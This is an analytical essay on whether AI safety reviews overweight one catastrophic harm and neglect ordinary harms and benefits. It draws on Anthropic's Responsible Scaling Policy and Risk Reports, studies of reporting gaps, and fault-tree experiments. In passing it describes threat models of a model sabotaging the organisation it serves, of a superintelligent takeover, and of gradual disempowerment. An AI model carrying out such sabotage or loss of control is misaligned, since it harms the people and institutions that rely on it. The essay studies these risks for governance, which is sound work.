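Even a small chance of catastrophe deserves extra weight if nobody can reverse the damage. Weitzman accepts that "wait and see" is a sensible policy for pollutants that soon leave the air, but carbon dioxide stays much longer. If its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

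AI harms also differ in how easily they can be limited or reversed. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives large-scale fraud as an example of a harm that society could limit as it happened, because early incidents would prompt banks to invest in better detection. An engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone could respond. Anthropic could loosen its biology block after two months, but a developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once people have downloaded them.

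But delay also does irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives. Suppose a model would save 4,000 life-years a year, and its developer holds it back for three months to build a safeguard. The delay loses 1,000 life-years. If the safeguard prevents the catastrophe in the earlier example for one year, it saves an expected 10,000 life-years if the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that year, but only 100 if the chance was 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky accepts this way of counting. He thinks the expected damage a safeguard prevents should outweigh its downsides, including delays to useful applications, and he calls this "a high bar".

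Irreversible disasters also deprive people of the chance to learn. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts rare global catastrophes with the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to manage a fishery. They have no such experience of an unprecedented catastrophe, and Wiener considers this a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. He names three causes of neglect:

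- The "unavailability heuristic": people underrate a danger when no example comes to mind.
- Mass numbing: concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.
- Underdeterrence: the threat of punishment or lawsuits has little force when a disaster could bankrupt those responsible or destroy the courts.

At Love Canal, residents could point to chemicals in their basements, and the public was more alarmed than the experts. Wiener expects the opposite for unprecedented disasters.

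AI fits this account only partly. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but films and headlines have made one easy to picture, so people may overrate the danger despite having no experience of it. If experts worry more than the public, they may understand the danger better, or they may be repeating one another, as in a cascade. Wiener's argument, which is about the public and politics, helps explain why a society would want specialists in rare disasters, but not whether their estimates are too high or too low. He also warns that precaution against such disasters can misplace priorities and create new catastrophic risks.

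### Why a few thresholds might bind better

If a company promises to weigh every harm and benefit before each release, staff with a launch date approaching and revenue at stake could probably find weights that favour going ahead. The if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks are meant to remove some of that discretion by fixing in advance the safeguards each capability requires.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments partly as a compromise. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can support the same commitment, because it will require little beyond testing if the capability never arrives. A capability threshold also gives testers a definite question to answer and gives the company time to build safeguards before it needs them.

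This approach requires a short list. Karnofsky would include a capability only if it meets five conditions:

- It could plausibly lead to harm that society does not already face.
- Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards.
- Without them, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- Developers could design a demanding test for it, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as hard as making a biological weapon.
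- It might emerge fairly soon.

The second condition excludes harms that a developer can easily reduce, because the developer should do so at once. The list may therefore leave out some large harms.

The argument depends on the probability of the harm, which the word "nontrivial" does not specify. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same damage is an expected loss of $1 million. When Karnofsky wrote, none of the research behind his proposed thresholds had produced a detailed public report.

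Older industries state how often a serious failure may occur. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI capability thresholds, by contrast, mainly show that a harm is possible, and often leave out how many people would attempt an attack and what else might stop them.

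Thresholds have also proved less binding than their supporters hoped. Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, describes another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Crossing the next thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down, and he felt enormous pressure to declare that its models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but this pressure works against focalism because a strict rule about the focal harm gives reviewers a motive to underrate it. He also credits the policy with making the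 models harder to trick into helping with weapons, although he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

### The review as a hazard check

On the division-of-labour defence, a safety review should concentrate on the worst harms and somebody else should add up the benefits and the other harms, just as a mechanic can test a car's brakes without estimating the value of its journeys. Engineers already have separate standards for the two tasks. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only the probability and severity of harm. They give priority to the second for frontier AI. They add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms can't be quantified, so a safety team that tried to total all the harms and benefits might produce a less reliable document.

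Narrowness can also make a test more informative. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how much testing EU regulators can fairly demand from developers. They want each evaluation to be specific to the risk it is meant to measure, and they suggest starting with tests that need few resources. In one such test, testers show a model the section of code that contains a planted security flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, so testers may not need a more realistic test that takes more resources. The method leaves out other kinds of cyberattack, but the researchers still consider it potentially suitable for the scenario it covers.

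However, readers often treat a hazard check as a verdict on the whole system, and the developer may do the same when deciding whether to release it. The division of labour that this defence relies on then does not exist, because nobody has assessed the system's other effects.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers who measure marginal risk against competitors' models may create a false sense of safety. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous one, reviewers can truthfully report a small increase each time while the total risk rises by 63%.

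Defenders concede much to critics who say that narrow reviews miss other harms. The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that the most important risks may not be the ones now getting attention. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Defenders must also accept that a review covering only the catastrophe can miss most of the expected damage. In the bottom row of the table, where the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the ordinary harm is ten times as large in expectation.

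## The case that narrow reviews miss other harms

A review can measure one severe danger well and still miss most of a system's harm. Critics who think this is the main fault of AI reviews argue that much of the harm depends on things outside the model, such as who uses it and what protections exist. They also argue that some harm builds up too slowly, or across too many systems, for a test of one model to detect.

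### Harm depends on more than the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model, so the model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails altogether.

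Suppose criminals use a model to write 100,000 phishing emails. If spam filters stop 99% of them, 1,000 reach their targets. If the filters stop only 90%, 10,000 do. A test of the model's writing would give the same result in both cases, although ten times as many emails get through in the second. So a test of the model alone can overstate the danger where defences are strong and understate it where they are weak.

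Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped would be to have it refuse all bioengineering questions. Two years later, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions, which was close to what they described. But they also wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 appeared to offer help unavailable elsewhere, so their point about online information may no longer hold for the strongest models.

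Their essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements on either side, because some safeguards work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

Real-world conditions can also make a harm worse than a model test suggests. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They add that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they would put most of the effort into strengthening defences because models that anyone can download are only months behind the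 best.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turn the idea that harm depends on context into a plan for testing. The team, at Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers, shown here with their example of misinformation:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Question about misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The model and its parts | How often does it produce false statements? |
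| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe the false statements? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does the public lose trust in shared sources of news? |

The approach comes from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each component separately and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole. That method fails where people and software interact freely, because a system can fail even when every part works. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the generative AI evaluations they knew of in October 2023, and most of these evaluations tested capabilities.

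Small effects also become visible at the systemic layer. If a chatbot led one in 10,000 of its regular users into serious debt, a trial with 1,000 users would have a 90% chance of finding no cases, but there would be 50,000 cases among 500 million users.

### Harms without a single event

When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media has done, which helps explain why neither markets nor regulators have corrected it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They list rising inequality, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance among the harms like those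 of social media.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains how such harms might add up to a catastrophe. The paper distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust one another and their governments, and countries struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response.

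Separate reviews of these problems could all be accurate and still miss the catastrophe, because part of the harm comes from the combination. Suppose a long blackout does 10 units of harm in a society that trusts its government, and distrust does 10 units of harm in a year without a blackout. If the two together do 100, the totals from two accurate reviews will still add up to only 20. The sum Σ wᵢΔxᵢ also leaves out the harm from the combination. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

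*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would tend to lose out to those that didn't.

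Tests of individual models would not reveal a gradual loss of control, because every AI system could do what its owner asked while people lost influence over society as a whole. Marginal risk would also be a poor guide, since if one company held back its model, a competitor's model might do the same work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

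Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws have become. Output alone could mislead, since an economy might grow quickly while people lost control of it. These measures describe whole countries, so a developer preparing a model for release would have little reason to collect them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of attitude, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. If Jedlička is right, critics of narrow reviews have made the football fans' mistake of forgetting what else will be going on. The objection is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could restrain companies. They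 answer that redistribution would leave citizens dependent on the state, which moves the problem from the economy to politics. However, both accounts describe a mechanism without estimating how probable the outcome is, so a reviewer would not know what number to use when adding these harms to a total.

### Overrating one harm while underrating the total

A review can give a focal harm too much weight and still understate the total damage AI does. Suppose a review puts the focal harm at 40 when its true size is 25, and omits other harms that total 50. It overstates the focal harm by 15 but understates the total by 35, because it reports 40 instead of 75.

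Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to holding both beliefs. They think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, one that spreads gradually and stays under human control, its systemic risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent, "speculative" because further research might show that its true probability is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more research is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

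The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that speculative risks can be set apart as a category and given low priority. The arithmetic supports this objection, because a risk that is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 500 averages 1 in 1,000. Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to research it, but it doesn't make the expected loss small.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls for equal attention to how social harms compound, and still treats research on superintelligence as important. On that view, reviewers should add to their work without dropping any of it. The argument does not depend on anyone overrating sudden catastrophes.

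The omissions matter most when a safeguard against the focal harm makes another harm worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, which might help contain a superintelligent system but would also concentrate the market. A review that considered only loss of control would count the restriction's benefit and leave out this harm. Wider access spreads power but could release a system that nobody can control.

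Reviews that omit harms may omit benefits too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments run largely by AI might reduce crime and improve public services. They don't weigh those gains against the loss of influence, and neither do the other critics.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics often add that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in experiments with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The experiments used headlines that ChatGPT had adapted from real news stories, presented in sets of five with short introductions. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

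In the first study, the headlines about existential risk slightly raised concern about immediate harms, with ratings of AI's capability to cause them rising by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third study, those ratings rose by 0.12 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The perceived impact of immediate harms fell in the second study and rose by 0.11 points in the third, but that rise was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

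One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes these results to mean that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The data don't support so strong a claim, because participants rated each risk on its own scale and could raise one rating without lowering another. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage.

Climate researchers have tested a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", according to which concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. Grist (2010) reported early evidence that Californians became less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue when unemployment rose in their county. But a question about the most important issue allows only one answer, so a person who has just lost a job may answer "the economy" and still be as worried about the environment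 as before.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown in Britain, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19.

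Among about 124 million tweets sent from Britain, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the six months after. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found that attention to both climate change and terrorism fell as the pandemic grew, but worry did not. The later journal article, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), concludes that attention to threats may be finite but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, and it calls the evidence mixed.

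Institutions may behave more like the tweets than like the survey answers. A team that spends eight months of the year testing for biological risk has four months left for everything else, however worried its members are about other harms. But a frightening topic can also attract new money and staff, in which case work on other harms need not shrink. Surveys of the public can't show which happens. Researchers would have to compare how the same organisations divided their staff and budgets before and after one harm became prominent.

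Even a clear shift of resources would not prove a mistake. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes "rational prioritization", in which people compare several threats and deliberately give some lower priority for a time. A safety team could do the same for the reasons defenders of narrow reviews give.

Reviews may also be narrow for reasons other than reviewers' attention. Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted because it is convenient for companies, which can test a model, declare it safe and know where their liability ends. They suspect that convenience also influences governments, because it is easier to issue an executive order restricting AI companies than to secure the laws, funding and cooperation needed to protect hospitals and power grids. If they are right, reviews would stay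 narrow even if every reviewer judged the focal harm correctly.

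## What published AI safety documents cover and leave out

Critics and defenders both describe AI reviews as narrow, but they rely mostly on examples. Reuel and colleagues measured the coverage. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

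Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each of the seven. A report with no evaluation scored 0, and a vague remark that the developer checks for bias scored 1. A concrete result with little detail about the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to interpret it scored 3.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, below the score for a vague remark, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven dimensions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as the year and the type of organisation, they had about 9 to 106 times the odds of a higher score, depending on the dimension.

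Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They found outside papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was almost certain to score well on bias, while a developer whose report never mentioned bias scored zero. The comparison shows that developers publish little about these harms, but it exaggerates how much more thorough outsiders are.

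Coverage has also changed over time. These yearly averages for developers' reports combine the study's quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models:

| Year | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

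Environmental reporting fell furthest. The mix of developers changed from year to year, which alone could produce a decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but made only vague mentions for its most recent release. The fall in bias reporting may not last, since the average rose to 1.09 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Working conditions for data labellers and moderators appeared in 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%), and outsiders hardly covered them either.

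These figures support the view that reviews miss other harms, but they don't measure how much harm the reviews miss. A company that doesn't mention its moderators, for example, may treat them well or badly. The figures also don't show how including the missing material would change an estimate of net welfare, because none of the seven dimensions is a benefit.

The study also can't show whether attention to one catastrophic harm displaced attention to others. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI security institute, but excluded them because they covered subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. A developer would therefore have received the same score whether it published 100 pages on biological weapons or none. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not whether its conclusions are right, so a report could receive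 a 3 while greatly overstating a harm. And because the seven dimensions are properties of a model or its production, the scores don't cover effects on inequality or public trust.

### What developers say about the gaps

To find out why coverage was so uneven, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing models at companies and non-profit organisations. The interviewees said sensitive content gets attention because companies worry that an offensive answer will damage their reputation, and because they already treat toxic output as a corporate risk. They also said sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other social harms, at least within one culture.

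One interviewee at a company said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. The first interviewee said a company was likely to run an evaluation if it would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

These explanations differ from focalism because someone who drops a subject that has become embarrassing, unlike the football fans, hasn't forgotten it. Environmental impact is the clearest example, because developers had published the figures in earlier years and so were able to report them.

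Other gaps are harder to blame on incentives. Reuel and colleagues found no reliable method for evaluating privacy or moderation labour, and one interviewee described designing new methods as "incredibly time consuming". Even a developer willing to report the emissions from training a model may lack the data, because the calculation depends on where the electricity came from, and some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose where their data centres are. Outside researchers can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out how many labellers worked on it or what they earned.

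Ten interviews are a small sample, and few developers outside Europe and North America responded. People also don't always know why their organisation neglects something. An engineer may sincerely cite a lack of methods when nobody looked for any because everyone was thinking about another risk. The interviews are therefore direct evidence of incentives and difficulty, but only weak evidence against misplaced attention as a cause.

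### The scope of Anthropic's policy

Frontier safety frameworks cover the biological and other severe risks that Reuel and colleagues excluded. One such framework is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current in early December. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It also considers other risks important and addresses them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

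Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering at least four threats:

- **Known weapons:** someone with basic technical training uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind.
- **Novel weapons:** a well-funded team uses a model in place of one of the few specialists who could help it develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
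- **Sabotage:** a model that an important organisation relies on interferes with its work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** AI speeds up research so much that it threatens international security or upsets the balance of power.

For each threat, Anthropic must publish the relevant test results, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy gives no method for this and no list of benefits to consider. Anthropic must provide a separate benefits analysis only if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems pose much of that risk anyway.

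This comparison could easily favour release because the harms are limited to four kinds of catastrophe, while the benefits could be anything good that the models do. A company needn't include fraud, lost jobs or harm to lonely users, so it could devote nearly all of its report to catastrophes and still overestimate the good its models do.

### Benefits in the Risk Reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. It has more than 100 pages. About 74 cover the four threats, and about four cover benefits.

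Those four pages contain some figures. For example, Anthropic gives non-profits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. But the report does not estimate how much anyone gained. It counts only the benefits that Anthropic provides beyond those of the industry as a whole, and it has little about the value of the models to ordinary users, who could often get similar help from a rival. Many of its examples are ways of making AI safer, such as publishing techniques that other developers can copy, testing models for dangerous abilities and advising policymakers.

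The risk-benefit determination is two sentences long. Anthropic considers the risks low and believes its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier lets it do several useful things. It adds that the benefits section may become more important as the risks rise.

This reasoning works only if the model's total harm is low, in which case a modest benefit is enough to justify it and a precise figure wouldn't change the decision. The report establishes at most that four kinds of catastrophe are unlikely. Suppose a model's expected catastrophic harm is 2 units, its ordinary harm is 60 and its benefits are 50. Subtracting only the catastrophic harm from the benefits gives a net gain of 48, but subtracting all the harm gives a net loss of 12.

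The February ratings are better evidence on exaggeration than the page count is. Anthropic wrote 74 pages about catastrophes and rated none of them above low. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. Reviewers can evidently study a danger at length without giving it an alarming rating, although even a low rating can be too high.

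The report also does not fit the pattern of probability neglect. In explaining why sabotage is a priority, Anthropic takes probability into account, though only in an illustrative calculation. It reasons that if AI models raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself.

Outside reviewers have mostly pressed for more caution. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic published the next report in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews cover one company's work on one threat, and METR specialises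 in severe risks and may share the company's focus.

Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel weapons is harder to interpret. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. The change corrected an exaggeration if the old wording covered models that posed little danger; otherwise, Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it, as one would expect given the pressure Karnofsky described to avoid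 crossing thresholds.

Anthropic said in August that its models still passed the cost-benefit test, according to a news report carried by Webull. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month describes the threats in far more detail than the previous report did. The chapter on misaligned models alone divides the safety argument into eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims.

A different document, Anthropic's first annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), covers the benefits and describes what the company's models have already done. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for instance, can now write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic doesn't measure these benefits against a baseline. Some of the pneumonia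 cases might have come to light without Claude, and detecting them doesn't establish that the patients were treated.

A reader can't subtract the harms in one document from the benefits in the other, because Anthropic presents the harms as ratings such as "very low" and the benefits as success stories.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), raises a different objection to weighing benefits against risks. It argues that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed, because developers can change it by how they build and test their models. On this view, a company that asks only whether the benefits exceed the risks may approve a release when a later or better-protected one would be better. Anthropic has acted on similar reasoning. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company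 had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. A full comparison would still have to include what users lose during the pause.

### Other frameworks and templates

Anthropic's short list is typical of the frameworks. Amazon's list has three capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

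Those criteria explain much of what the framework leaves out. A slow decline in the free press might be severe, but it would be hard to measure in a model and wouldn't happen all at once. OpenAI's criteria exclude it, so its absence is weak evidence of whether anyone at the company thinks about it. The measurability rule could still bias the framework toward harms that are easier to measure, because a harm can be large even when nobody has a good test for it. The interviewees who found sensitive content easier to measure described the same tendency.

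Governments have reinforced this scope by basing laws on such frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If companies run evaluations when the law requires it, these laws will lead to more evaluations of the same few risks.

Documents can require an account of benefits when their purpose calls for it. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Before an agency uses AI for a high-impact purpose, one with serious consequences for people's rights or safety, it must write an impact assessment. The assessment must state the intended purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics such as shorter waiting times or, where metrics aren't feasible, by a qualitative analysis. It must also cover costs and the potential effects on privacy and civil rights.

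An agency can estimate a system's benefits more easily than a model developer can. It knows who will use the system, for what, and what happened before, so it can compare waiting times with and without AI. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to add up the effects of millions of different uses, most of which it can't observe. Requiring a benefits section keeps an agency from leaving benefits out, but the agency could exaggerate them because it makes the estimates itself and wants its project to go ahead.

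### Attention, incentives and deliberate scope

The best explanation for why frontier safety frameworks cover so few harms is that developers deliberately limit their scope. Anthropic and OpenAI both state what they leave out and publish criteria for the choice. Anthropic's February Risk Report mentions child safety, political bias, suicide, the encouragement of delusions and effects on jobs, but assigns them to other teams. Anthropic says it keeps them outside the report's scope because concentrating on a few threats should produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". This version of the division-of-labour defence depends on the other teams' findings reaching whoever makes the final decision.

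Incentives explain more of the gaps in ordinary model reports. Developers stopped publishing environmental figures they knew how to produce, and people inside companies said embarrassment and politics had influenced what they reported. This fits the suspicion that companies keep reviews narrow for convenience. However, the study covers only what companies publish, and they may assess more in private.

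A general shift of attention towards catastrophe doesn't explain why environmental reporting nearly disappeared while reporting on sensitive content held up much better over the same years. Timing is a rough way to test that explanation. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, about when Reuel and colleagues date the significant drop in environmental reporting. But the simple averages had already fallen from 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.73 in the second quarter of 2023. The sample also includes many academic and non-profit developers that had no such policy.

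Focalism could still have influenced the choice of threats. Anthropic describes the four in its February report as "particularly salient", and salience drives the focusing illusion. Its main criterion is sounder, since it combines high potential damage with high likelihood. The company also checks threats against history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. Yet it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and "other times simply reason[s] informally". If a vivid danger seemed more likely than it was during those informal discussions, it would have met the main criterion, and readers could not tell from the published report.

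## What happens when experts judge one risk at a time

Frontier safety frameworks sort the dangers of AI into short lists, and psychologists have found that lists affect judgment. In experiments on breakdowns and illnesses, people gave too little weight to causes that a list left out and, as a result, more weight to the causes it named. These experiments were not about AI, so applying their findings to AI risks is an extrapolation. The Delphi study of 272 AI experts is more direct evidence of how specialists judge AI harms, although it did not test for this error.

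### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two further groups saw trees with three branches missing, and they should have moved the missing percentages to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the averages:

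| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
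| Correct figure for "all other", given the full-tree answers | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% although the students had learned nothing new about batteries. Omitting other factors inflated the battery's share, so inflated weights and omitted factors are not always independent mistakes.

In a second study, people estimated how likely a car was to fail to start. Those who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one. Leaving out causes made each remaining cause seem like a larger share of the problem and made the problem as a whole seem less likely. If AI reviewers behave the same way, a short list of threats would lead them to overrate each listed threat's share of the harm and underrate the total.

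People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the researchers split one heading into two. Adding detail beneath a heading had only small effects. Anthropic's policy lists known weapons and novel weapons as separate threats, while OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical risks under one heading. If the effect carries over, Anthropic's reviewers would give weapons somewhat more weight just because they are listed as two threats.

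Experience helped less than one might hope. The researchers repeated the study with garage mechanics who had worked for about 15 years on average. Sixteen of them saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. They put 22% of failures under "all other problems", but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should be 44%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people, which is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But these groups were small, and the mechanics still put more than half of the missing share on the wrong branches.

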